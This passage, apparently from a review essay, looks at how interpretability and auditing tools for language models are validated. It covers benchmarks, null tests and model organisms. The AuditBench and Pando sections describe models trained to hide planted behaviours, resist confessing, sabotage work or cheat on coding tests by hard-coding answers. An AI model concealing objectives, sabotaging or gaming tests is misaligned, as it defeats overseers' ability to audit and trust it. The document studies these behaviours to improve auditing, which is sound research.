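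Tests with complete ground truth have not settled which design is best. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a separate run on the same benchmark in which Matryoshka came last of four designs. TopK, which the original comparison had not included, came first. The two papers allowed different numbers of active features and measured recovery differently. The original paired each learned feature with a different true feature, while *Sanity Checks* averaged the similarity of the best matches.

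The benchmark may be more useful for testing the scores researchers use on real models. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examined a popular suite of such scores that Chanin had helped to create. One score, spurious correlation removal, starts with a classifier that has learned to confuse two concepts, such as being a doctor and being male. It measures how much of the confusion disappears after researchers switch off the autoencoder's features for the irrelevant concept. Chanin built a perfect autoencoder from the true features, and the score ranked it below 11 of 35 trained autoencoders.

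Even this result depends partly on the simulation, since the correlation between this score and true quality ranged from +0.90 to −0.10 across reasonable variants of the artificial data. But Chanin also found that the score could fall while autoencoders were being trained on a real language model, Gemma-2-2B, which is evidence against the score that doesn't depend on the simulation.

### More than one right answer

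All these tests assume there is one correct explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption on networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could do this in several ways, such as checking for "either, but not both" or for "the first without the second, or the second without the first".

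The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. Méloux and colleagues ran every possible circuit in it as a separate network and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron as a logical operation and found an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

One neuron can have two interpretations. Suppose its activation is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one is 1, and 0.9 when both are. The neuron computes OR if anything above 0.3 counts as "on", and AND if the cutoff is 0.7.

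Starting from a proposed algorithm did not help Méloux and colleagues find a single explanation. They tried two algorithms for XOR and used swaps like those in *InterpBench* to look for them in the network. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in 159 different ways altogether. The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, but the reduction levelled off after about four functions.

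This affects how far to trust *InterpBench*'s answer key, because a different algorithm could also pass every swap test. But step 3 of the training limits which components can matter, so the list of components in the circuit is more reliable than the account of what each one computes. The benchmark scores circuit-finding methods against that list.

Méloux and colleagues discuss the reply that several explanations can be acceptable if each lets people predict and control the network. Classical mechanics, for example, has Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations that describe the world differently but predict the same results. This reply works for XOR, where four combinations of inputs cover every case. It is less reassuring for a language model, because two explanations could give the same predictions for every prompt an auditor tried but different predictions about when the model would deceive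 someone.

Another reply is that the criteria were too lenient. Running a circuit on its own shows that it could produce the behaviour, not that the full network relies on it. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for the components it leaves out. They doubt that choosing the simplest explanation would be enough, and in their experiments doing so still left more than one.

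The networks were also tiny, and the problem might disappear in large ones. Méloux and colleagues think anyone who expects this should explain why. In a somewhat larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of neurons within selected groups, in language models from three families. Alternative circuits were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident, so the problem also occurs in language models. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible choices in a circuit analysis and found that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable, so they can't be dismissed as different descriptions of the same mechanism.

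### How much a pass or a failure should count

Lindner and colleagues call tests on compiled networks a minimum bar, and the other benchmarks rest on similar reasoning. On this view, a method that cannot explain a simple, fully known system probably cannot explain a language model, but success is only weak evidence that it can, because the method may have succeeded only because the system is simple.

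The GradCAM result and the simple z-score that nearly matched the winner of DREAM3 both support the part about success. The part about failure has exceptions. GENIE3 did very badly on the DREAM3 networks but later won DREAM5. Lindner and colleagues themselves warn that some methods might need features that only real models have.

As a hypothetical example, suppose that half of all new tools would work on real models, and that 95% of those pass an artificial test, as do 60% of the rest. A tool that passes then has a 61% chance of working (0.95 / (0.95 + 0.60)), while one that fails has an 11% chance (0.05 / (0.05 + 0.40)).

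| Test | Working tools that pass | Other tools that pass | Chance the tool works after a pass | Chance after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy and fair | 95% | 60% | 61% | 11% |
| Easy, but unfair to some working tools | 70% | 60% | 54% | 43% |
| Hard, and unfair to some working tools | 70% | 10% | 88% | 25% |

The usual argument describes the first row. In the second row, neither a pass nor a failure provides much evidence. In the third, a pass is good evidence that a tool can do the real job, because few tools could pass otherwise.

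A method's failure on an artificial system is strong evidence against it only when the system satisfies the method's assumptions and the answer key describes what the method is meant to find. *SynthSAEBench* comes close to meeting both conditions for sparse autoencoders, so their imperfect scores there should be taken seriously as a fault in current designs. The low scores of gradient-based methods on *InterpBench* deserve less weight until someone rules out small gradients as the cause. Researchers could test this by stopping the training slightly earlier, while a few swap tests still fail, and checking whether those methods catch up with ACDC.

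## Language models trained to have a hidden behaviour

Model organisms are language models in which researchers have planted a behaviour, and they are interpretability's version of semi-synthetic data. Planting the behaviour may change more of the model than researchers intended, a concern that also arose in the dispute over the heart data.

### How researchers plant a behaviour

Sheshadri and colleagues used two common methods to build AuditBench, a set of 56 models that each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Most of their results come from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta.

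With the first method, transcript distillation, the researchers prompted a version of Claude to display the behaviour in conversations and trained Llama to produce the same replies. Each Llama model was trained on 3,000 of these conversations and 3,000 ordinary ones. With the second, synthetic document fine-tuning, they trained Llama on 40,000 invented documents about PRISM-4, a fictional AI in which evaluators had observed the behaviour. Llama then displayed the behaviour whenever its instructions identified it as PRISM-4.

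Many of these models confessed when asked. The team therefore collected prompts that drew out confessions, rewrote the answers to remove the confessions, and trained the models again. They trained half of the models only on the rewritten answers and the rest with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which also uses the original confessions as examples of what to avoid. The KTO models confessed less often.

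Another method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt. To make a model favour Italian food, for example, a researcher could pair an answer recommending risotto with one recommending curry, and training would make the first more likely relative to the second. Researchers can also use a finished model organism as a teacher and train a second model, the student, to imitate its answers.

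### The traces that narrow training leaves

Training a model on a single subject can leave a mark on its activations even when it is processing something unrelated. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, looked for such marks in 33 model organisms:

1. They ran the original and the fine-tuned model on 10,000 random web texts and recorded the activations in the middle layer at the first five tokens (words or parts of words).
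2. They subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's, and averaged the differences over all the texts.
3. They translated the average difference into words by inserting it into a model and recording which words the model then predicted.
4. They also added the difference to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answered unrelated questions, a technique called steering.

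Averaging tends to cancel what is specific to one text and leaves what fine-tuning added to all of them. The resulting words included "culinary" for a model trained on false facts about baking, and "stocks" and "investments" for one trained on risky financial advice. A third model, trained only on sequences of numbers, had come to express a love of cats, and its words included "cat" and "kitty".

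Minder and colleagues gave these results to an AI agent and asked it to work out what each model had been trained to do. The agent identified at least the general subject of the training for 91% of the model organisms. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with ten times as many prompts. The first agent still reached 82% when it could not prompt the models.

This is much easier than a real audit. Minder and colleagues found that broad training, of the kind that turns a raw language model into a chatbot, leaves little or no such trace. A tool could therefore score well on model organisms by detecting the subject of their training data, then find nothing in a model that had learned an undesirable behaviour during ordinary training.

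They suspect that the trace comes from overfitting. If every training document is about cake, a model can improve its predictions by making cake more likely everywhere. To test this, they took three models and reset the activations along the trace's direction to their original values. All three became worse at predicting their training documents, so the trace had been helping them there. Two of the three became better at predicting ordinary web text, as overfitting would imply. The third was a Gemma model in which almost any such reset did harm, so its result on web text is weak evidence for or against overfitting.

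Mixing unrelated text into the training data reduced the traces. One unrelated text for every ten training documents made a large difference, and with equal amounts the agent's average grade never rose above 2 out of 5. In one small Llama model, however, mixing also weakened the model's belief in the false facts, so there was less for a tool to find. This belief weakened much less in the other two models.

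### AuditBench and the effect of training

In AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues varied how they planted a behaviour and how they trained the model to conceal it. Their auditor was an AI agent, which can repeat an audit many times, whereas an earlier blind auditing game had used human teams. The agent chatted with a model, usually with the help of one extra tool, and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. An audit succeeded if any guess was right.

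With no extra tool, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits. The three best tools were all black-box, and each used a second AI to write varied prompts for the model under audit. The best one, which had the model continue raw text outside the usual chat format, raised success to 58.0%. A white-box tool that steered the model towards honesty lowered success to 22.3%, partly because the steered models claimed to have faults they did not have.

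White-box tools were most useful on models trained on documents without KTO, where they raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference on the matching models trained on transcripts, and they lowered success by more than three percentage points on the KTO models.

The comparison slightly favoured the best black-box tools, which could write new prompts to follow up the agent's suspicions. The tools that read activations, including sparse autoencoders, used the same 50 generic prompts each time. The agent also failed to use some good evidence. In a model that cheated on programming tests by hard-coding the expected answers, the sparse autoencoder found features related to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues call this failure the tool-to-agent gap. When it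 occurs, a low score is due more to the agent than to the tool.

The training method affected the agent's success about as much as the choice of tool did. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded on 51.3% of models trained on documents without KTO and 22.2% of models trained on transcripts with KTO. But the team had not made the behaviours equally strong. If one model flatters users in nine answers out of ten and another in three out of ten, the agent may find the flattery more easily in the first model just because it occurs more often.

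### Matching the strength of the behaviour

Szablewski and colleagues removed most of that difference in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They trained 61 model organisms from two small models, OLMo2-1B and Google's gemma-3-1b-it, with three harmless behaviours: believing eight false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian dishes whenever food came up, and mentioning submarines in any military context.

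They planted each behaviour in seven ways. Six used transcripts, documents or DPO, each with and without an equal amount of unrelated data. The seventh, which they call integrated training, repeated the DPO stage of OLMo's original training with some of its data altered to contain the behaviour. This is closer to how a developer might instil an unwanted behaviour by accident.

To match the strength of a behaviour, the team counted how often each model showed it on prompts meant to trigger it, then adjusted the learning rate and the amount of training data. On new prompts, nearly all the variants were within six percentage points of the integrated one. For example, if the integrated model mentioned submarines in 60% of its answers about the military, a variant within that range would mention them in 54% to 66%. The behaviours were rare on unrelated prompts, at 0.14% on average. The team left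 the submarine models trained on documents out of the main results because an AI investigator could often guess the behaviour from those models' ordinary answers.

The team also trained 96 students from these models and from models that showed the behaviour only because of an instruction in the prompt. They tested the models with four white-box methods, including activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. An AI investigator that did not know the planted behaviour read the oracle's answers and tried to identify it:

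| Models tested | How often the investigator identified the behaviour |
|---|---|
| All trained model organisms | 41.1% |
| Those with integrated training | 10.8% |
| All students of trained model organisms | 16.3% |
| Students of transcript-trained teachers | 28.9% |
| Students of document-trained teachers | 21.7% |
| Students of DPO-trained teachers | 5.6% |

The students showed the behaviours about as often as their teachers, so weaker behaviour does not explain the lower scores. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the texts researchers use to plant behaviours are stylistically odd and leave detectable traces in the model, whereas a student learns from a teacher's ordinary answers. They did not test this directly, but another of their experiments supports it. When they trained new submarine models on differently generated data and matched the strength of the behaviour, it was generally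 harder to detect. The students themselves were trained on transcripts, so the name of a training method is a poor guide to how easy a model will be to audit.

Integrated training usually produced some of the hardest models to interpret. Otherwise, the ranking of training methods changed from one behaviour to another, and often between OLMo and Gemma. Chance in training probably doesn't explain this, since changing the order of the training data made little difference, but the team could check that only for the cake behaviour, which was hard to detect in most variants. A developer who tests a tool on one model organism therefore can't tell how much of the score is due to the tool and how much to the choice of model.

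The results on mixing in unrelated data contradict those of Minder and colleagues. In eight comparisons using activation oracles on OLMo models, mixing clearly lowered success twice, raised it twice and made little difference four times.

Some of the disagreement may come from the measurements. Minder and colleagues did not use activation oracles or keep the behaviour equally strong, so weaker false facts could account for part of the decline they saw. Szablewski and colleagues also found lower scores for mixed models somewhat more often than higher ones when they used the logit lens, which converts activations partway through a network into the words they would predict. Much of their unrelated data contained duplicates, which may have made it less effective. At the least, mixing does not reliably make a model organism harder to audit.

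Most of the strongest results also required comparing a model organism with the model it came from. An auditor of a new commercial model may not have an earlier version known to lack the behaviour.

### Pando: when a model's own explanation gives the answer away

Sometimes a tool appears to work because the model would have revealed its behaviour to anyone who asked. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) controlled for this by training 720 models to make yes-or-no decisions that follow a known rule. In one scenario, the decision is whether to buy a car, and the input lists ten fields, such as year, colour and horsepower. The rule is a decision tree that uses between one and four of these fields.

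A third of the models also learned to explain their decisions correctly, and another third to give a false explanation that cited only fields the rule ignored. The rest had no training in explanation. An AI agent saw ten of a model's decisions, in most cases with one additional source of information, and then predicted its decisions on 90 new inputs. These are the percentages it predicted correctly:

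| Additional information | No explanation training | Correct explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| RelP | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradient | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

The gradient method estimates how much a small change in each field would shift the decision. RelP refines this by changing how importance passes back through the network's layers. When the models explained themselves correctly, asking them worked best. When they didn't, the two gradient-based methods beat the agent that had no additional information by roughly three to five percentage points. The other white-box methods did no better than that agent.

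Zhong and colleagues also derived a limit on how much any tool can help:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(I / 2)

Here I is the information, in nats (a unit like bits), that the tool's output adds about the model's decision on a new input, beyond what the example decisions and the model's explanation provide. If I is 0.005, the gain is at most 5 percentage points. If a correct explanation already gives the whole rule, I is zero and no tool can add anything.

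To see why most white-box methods failed, the team turned each method's output into an importance score for each field and measured what made the scores vary. If a method gives "brand" a score of 9 and "colour" a score of 2 in every model, regardless of the model's rule, the scores vary only with the field's name and don't help predict decisions. A useful method would give "brand" a high score only in models whose rule uses it.

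In 80 of the car models, after allowing for a field's name and value, whether the rule used that field explained 56% of the variation in RelP's scores and 19% in the gradient method's. For the logit lens, it explained 2%, while the field's name explained 47%. The logit lens was mostly detecting that the input mentioned a field, which is clear from reading the input. For a sparse autoencoder with features selected by gradient, neither the name nor the rule explained much.

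The gradient methods had some advantages here. Each field was a separate group of words in the input, and each decision was a single yes or no, whereas a hidden objective may not correspond to any particular words. The sparse autoencoders came from a public collection trained on the original Gemma models, so they may have missed what fine-tuning added.

Pando also includes a simple program with no access to the model's internals. It searches for decision trees that fit the ten examples and combines their votes on each new input. It scored 77.1, 76.3 and 78.5 in the three conditions, ahead of the gradient method in two and only 0.2 points behind RelP in the last. The program's design assumes that the rule is a decision tree, which no real auditor would know. Even so, looking inside the model helped only about as much as knowing what kind of rule to look for.

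RelP was better at identifying which fields mattered. On the hardest rules, in models with no explanation training, it scored about 23 points higher than the agent with no additional information on a combined measure of precision and recall for the fields. But every method's predictions on those rules were only 57% to 61% accurate, because the agent also needed to find the right thresholds. A list of the right fields might still help an auditor decide what to test next.

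### When planting damages the model

Traces can make a planted behaviour too easy to find, but damage from training can make a tool look worse than it is. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) re-examined models from Pando and the *Lottery*. In Pando, models trained to answer only yes or no had lost some of their ability to hold a conversation, and their written reasoning on maths problems no longer resembled the original model's. Retraining 80 of them with DPO repaired much of this. The logit lens tended to improve most at helping an agent recover the rule in the models that regained the most general knowledge and conversational ability. Among the *Lottery* models, the logit lens also worked better on those that had kept more of the original model's abilities.

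The pattern was less clear in a new set of models with planted medical biases, such as choosing lower doses for Asian patients. For the racial bias, a tool related to the logit lens detected more of the bias in models that had kept more medical knowledge. For a gender bias, it detected less in models that had kept more conversational ability. These are correlations, so something else about the training could explain both the damage to the models and the tool's performance.

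Wang, Bau and Wallace recommend DPO over ordinary fine-tuning, followed by moving the weights partway back to those of the original model:

new weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × trained weights

In one model with a bias about patients' age, the bias stayed as strong as before when q was 0.8, but became too weak when q was 0.6 or lower. Lowering q, which moves the model back towards the original, also raised its medical accuracy from 0.82 to as high as 0.97, where 1 is the original model's accuracy.

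They advise against routinely mixing in general chat data, although Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as the planted behaviour can withstand. In the medical models, chat data changed the style of the written reasoning. With one source, bullet-point lists appeared in 11.1% of responses, compared with 1.5% for the original. These models had almost no readable traces in their activations to begin with, so there was little for mixing to remove. Mixing may still be worthwhile for models trained on thousands of documents about one subject.

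Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, a research note from 2026, reports a more obvious problem. The team tested versions of the AuditBench models built on Qwen, a Chinese open model, without telling them they were PRISM-4. The versions trained on documents still mentioned PRISM-4 or its fictional developer in 15.2% of 18,584 completions. One model, given only the words "Imagine a world", wrote about PRISM-4's lack of transparency.

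The note also reports that many model organisms had become worse at following instructions and less consistent in their preferences, and that some no longer reasoned properly. One of AuditBench's developers replied that the team had deliberately trained the Qwen models in a format without reasoning, and that its main results came from the Llama models. Another commenter objected that training a model to flatter or write poetically should make it worse at following precise instructions. Neither reply explains the leaked training text, which matters more for testing auditing tools. In the same discussion, independent researchers reported a tool that collects a model's completions and picks out those to which a trusted reference model assigns a much lower probability. An auditor using it identified AuditBench's behaviours 73% of the time, a higher rate than with any tool in the original comparison.

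Some developers now check for such damage. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) compares its model organism with the original model on general abilities and consistency of preferences. The model organism, which deliberately does badly at finding difficult vulnerabilities, stays close to the original on general abilities.

### Large models, dangerous behaviours and behaviours nobody planted

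The *Lottery* used models with about one billion parameters, Pando two billion and AuditBench mostly 70 billion. Szablewski and colleagues used harmless behaviours to stand in for deception and deliberate underperformance. They think their models are probably too small for more sophisticated behaviour, so it is unclear whether their findings about training methods hold for larger models that are good at hiding something.

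One test has used a much more capable model with a dangerous behaviour. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic, the company that develops it. A human auditor working with an AI agent distinguished all three from two harmless versions. But they studied the models' behaviour rather than their activations, so the result is not evidence for white-box tools. The saboteurs were not trained to conceal what they were doing, and the AI agent flagged only one of them in its own report.

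One argument for relying on model organisms is that researchers can make them harder to audit than any real model, so a tool that works on them should also work on real models. In *three types of model organism*, Francis Rhys Ward calls these worst-case model organisms and includes AuditBench among them. AuditBench models resist confessing, but readable traces and leaked training text can make them easier to audit in other ways. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their AuditBench models may be easier to audit than models whose bad behaviour arose more diffusely.

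*on model organisms 1*, a post by a researcher at Arcadia, compares AuditBench's models to mice that biologists have engineered to get cancer. These mice tend to be young and otherwise healthy, while human patients are often old and have weak immune systems, so a treatment that works in the mice may fail in people. Similarly, two models could show the same deception for different internal reasons, and a tool might detect it in only one of them.

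Szablewski and colleagues expect behaviours to be harder to detect the earlier in training a model acquires them. Results from their integrated models are consistent with this, but integrated training changed only one late stage of training, and the researchers still chose the behaviour and wrote it into the data.

Emergent misalignment is closer to a behaviour that nobody planted. Researchers train a model on something narrow, such as risky financial advice, and it also starts to behave badly in unrelated situations. Minder and colleagues included six such models. Given only the activation differences and the steered answers, their agent recognised the bad training data or some abnormal behaviour in three of them. But the agent could pass just by naming the subject of the training data. To test whether a tool can find the behaviour that nobody planted, researchers would have to grade it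 only on whether it discovers the wider misalignment.

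## Null tests and simple baselines

Researchers can grade a tool on a model organism because they know what they planted in it. Two other controls work on any model, including one that nobody understands. A null test runs the tool where there is nothing to find, and a baseline comparison measures the tool against a simpler method.

### The dead salmon

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain where the signal significantly predicted the emotional content. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) attributes the error to a missing correction for multiple comparisons. If an analysis tests 10,000 points in a brain and accepts any result that noise would produce only once in 1,000 tries, about 10 points will pass even when there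 is no real signal. The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests, so to keep the chance of any false result below 5%, a point would pass only if its p-value were below 0.000005.

Biologists can create a null by shuffling the labels on their samples, as Li and colleagues did with the melanoma data. Interpretability researchers can also replace a network's weights with random numbers, which erases what the network learned but keeps its architecture. Adebayo and colleagues used this method in 2018 to test saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that a network supposedly relied on. Some maps still looked plausible after the weights were randomised, so a researcher judging them by eye could have accepted an explanation of a network that retained nothing from training.

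### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran the same kind of check on sparse autoencoders. They used Pythia, a family of open language models with between 70 million and about 7 billion parameters, and trained autoencoders on several versions of each model:

- the ordinary trained model
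- the model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance
- the same, but with the original embeddings (the vectors that represent each token at the input) left in place
- the model as it was before training began
- a control, in which the trained model received fresh random noise instead of an embedding every time a token occurred

The study sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. A language model read the texts that activated each feature most strongly and described the feature. It then used the description to judge whether highlighted words in other texts activated the feature. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored near chance. The gap between trained and random was wider in the smallest models, which fits an earlier finding that such scores separated trained from random one-layer networks.

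Features from the random networks tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens, even in late layers. One was active on the word "small", and the language model described it as responding to adjectives of size. Such a description can score well because "small" is easy to recognise, even though the network had learned nothing about size. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of words, and some still had accurate descriptions.

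This error differs from the one in the salmon study. The salmon's brain had no response to the photographs, whereas a random network does pass on information about which words it received, and an autoencoder may describe that information correctly. An early version of the paper was titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. Heap and colleagues later changed the title to one that faults the metrics, which fits the evidence better. They explicitly leave open whether autoencoders find more in trained models than in random ones. The scores measure how well a description predicts when a feature is active, and a high score doesn't show that the network learned the feature or uses it.

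A metric can pass this null test. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work on chess-playing networks, where autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. They suggest that meaningful concepts in language tend to be rare, which suits a sparse autoencoder even when the network is untrained, but that useful chess concepts, such as a knight fork, may not be rare.

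### How much did the network add?

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the random network into a formal test. Researchers run a method on the trained network and on B randomised copies, then calculate

p = (1 + number of randomised copies that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

If 3 of 100 copies match the trained network's score, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. With 20 copies, the lowest possible p is 1/21, just under the usual threshold of 0.05, so the test need not take much compute.

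The paper applies this to probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read some property from a network's activations. It used 100 randomised networks in each of three experiments:

| Property | Model | Compared with random guessing | Compared with randomised networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive | BERT | Every layer much better | No layer significantly better |
| Part of speech of each word | BERT | Better, with a peak in the middle layers | Only the middle layers significantly better |
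| Latitude and longitude of a named place | Pythia, 160 million parameters | Much better, even at the embeddings | Better by the final layers |

Despite the first result, BERT, an early Google language model, may still have learned something about sentiment. The probe used the average of the activations over each review, and even in a random network that average probably reflects which words the review contained. A word such as "awful" is a strong clue to sentiment. The trained network's advantage over the random ones also grew in later layers, though not enough to pass the test.

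In the place-name experiment, the randomised networks kept their trained embeddings. A probe on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. A probe after the random layers explained about 38%, and one after the trained layers explained slightly more than the probe on the embeddings. A researcher who compared the probe on the trained layers only with guessing would have credited those layers with the whole result. If the researchers had also randomised the embeddings, they would have been testing whether the model had learned any geography, rather than whether its layers added to what the embeddings held. The result of a null test is hard to interpret unless researchers say exactly what they randomised.

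The paper calls this test a low bar and proposes that researchers treat every explanation as a statistical estimate. They would state which questions the explanation should answer, what kinds of explanation they considered, and how they measure error. For a circuit, one question might be how far the model's preference for "Mary" falls when they replace one attention head's output. If the circuit predicts a fall of 2.0 and the real fall is 1.5, the error is 0.5. The best explanation has the smallest average error across the questions, and researchers should also report how much that average varies when they repeat the analysis.

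If several incompatible explanations do equally well, researchers should report all of them. A null test can't reveal that there are several. The XOR networks that Méloux and colleagues searched really did compute XOR, but they supported thousands of explanations of how.

Under the proposal, researchers could still choose questions that suit their favourite explanation, but the choice would be visible. The proposal also exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to suggest hypotheses. That exemption matters for audits because someone searching thousands of features for a hidden objective is exploring. The null test should come later, when the auditor claims to have found a hidden objective.

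### Randomising the tool instead of the network

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* randomises parts of the autoencoder, not the language model. The encoder determines when each feature is active, and the decoder gives each feature a direction in the model's activations. One version kept the decoder's directions fixed at their random starting values throughout training, and another did the same with the encoder's weights. A third, "soft-frozen" version let each decoder direction move, but kept its cosine similarity to its random starting direction at 0.8 or above.

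The headline comparison looks bad for sparse autoencoders because the partly random versions scored about as well as the fully trained ones. The partly random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the fully trained ones, and 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting concepts with a few features. They scored 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing, which tests whether changing features can make a model place Paris in Japan without altering what it says about the city's language.

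But most of the closest matches come from the soft-frozen version, which is less random than it sounds, because its directions could still change a great deal in training and its encoder was free to learn as well. If a direction has a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point, the rest of it can have a length of 0.6 (since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1), and training can point that part in any direction perpendicular to the starting point. The direction could therefore reach a similarity of 0.6 to a real feature, while two random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of the main experiment's activations typically have a similarity of only about 0.02.

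The fully frozen versions give a more mixed result:

| Measure | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variation reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Causal editing | 0.72–0.74 | Up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

Reconstruction and causal editing distinguish trained autoencoders from these stricter nulls, but concept detection barely does. At one setting, the fully trained autoencoder and one with a frozen decoder both scored 0.70, while one with a frozen encoder scored 0.65. Among more than 70,000 features, some will match almost any concept by chance.

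Small gaps also have to be compared with the noise in the metric. Chanin scored the same autoencoder five times with different random seeds. For automated interpretability, the scores from two single runs had to differ by about 0.016 before the difference was reliable. Targeted probe perturbation tests whether switching off a few features damages only the intended classifier. For one version of this test, the scores had to differ by 0.083, and the average score was only 0.094, so a large relative improvement could be due to noise alone.

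### Linear baselines for gene perturbation

A tool can pass a null test and still perform worse than a simpler method. In DREAM3, a z-score computed with one line of arithmetic nearly matched the winner. Some deep networks predict how disabling or activating a gene will change a cell's gene expression. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues (2025) found that these networks did not yet beat simple linear models on well-calibrated metrics, according to Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues. They also cite geneRNIB, a continually updated benchmark of network inference, where simple correlational models often beat more complex ones.

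A poorly calibrated metric can make almost any baseline look strong. Suppose that disabling a gene changes 20 of 1,000 other genes by one unit each. A baseline that predicts no change has an average error of 0.02. A network that predicts those 20 changes perfectly but is wrong by 0.05 on every other gene has an average error of 0.049, more than twice as large. If only the 20 changed genes are scored, the network has no error and the baseline has an average error of 1. Neither metric suits every purpose. Averaging over all the genes hides the network's success on the ones that changed, while scoring only those genes doesn't penalize a method for predicting changes everywhere. Before concluding that a complex method has failed, researchers should check that an uninformative prediction scores badly on the metric they used.

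Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues add that even a successful prediction may provide little information about regulation, because a model can predict the average shift in expression without identifying which genes caused it directly.

### AxBench: detecting and steering concepts

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of this kind for sparse autoencoders. It tested methods on two tasks, using Google's Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Each of the four test settings used 500 concepts taken from the published labels of autoencoder features. In the detection task, a method had to tell whether a text contained a concept. In the steering task, it had to make the model work the concept into its answer to an unrelated instruction.

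A language model wrote the examples, 144 per concept for training and about 72 for testing detection. Some test texts used a word from the concept in a different sense, to catch methods that only matched words. For steering, another language model gave each answer three separate scores of 0, 1 or 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three. An answer with scores of 2, 1 and 1 got 3 / (1/2 + 1/1 + 1/1) = 1.2, and an answer with any zero got zero.

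Difference-in-means, one of the simplest methods, averages the activations for texts with the concept and subtracts the average for texts without it. Researchers detect the concept by measuring how far a new text's activations point in the resulting direction, and they use the same direction for steering.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
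| LoRA (a cheap form of fine-tuning) | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (introduced in *AxBench*) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by its published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |

The two autoencoder rows show how much equal data matters. The other trained methods had labelled examples of each concept, while the autoencoder had only a language model's label for one of its features. When Wu and colleagues used the same examples to choose the feature, its detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, so most of the apparent gap in detection came from picking the wrong feature when a better one was available. Steering did not improve. A feature that detects a concept well may therefore be a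 poor way to produce it, and the linear probe shows this even more clearly.

The program in the last row only counted words, without using the model's activations, but it scored almost as well as the improved autoencoder. Wu and colleagues say it exploits statistical biases in machine-written text. A detection score of about 0.91 on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a method has read anything useful from the activations.

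Two other results from 2025 point the same way. In probing studies, researchers compare a classifier that uses a few autoencoder features with supervised methods trained on the same labels. Chanin cites *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), by Kantamneni and colleagues, among other papers, for doubts about how autoencoders compare with supervised baselines. Chanin later found that a probing score based on this work, with 113 datasets, was the most reliable of the six kinds of score in the audit, though even that score did not separate variants of the same autoencoder design well. Google DeepMind also reported negative results, which *Sanity Checks* cites alongside AxBench as evidence that autoencoders underperform on practical tasks.

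### A partial rebuttal

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that AxBench underrated autoencoders because the published labels were poor. Wu and colleagues had partly conceded this, noting that the labels tend to describe particular tokens and miss more abstract concepts.

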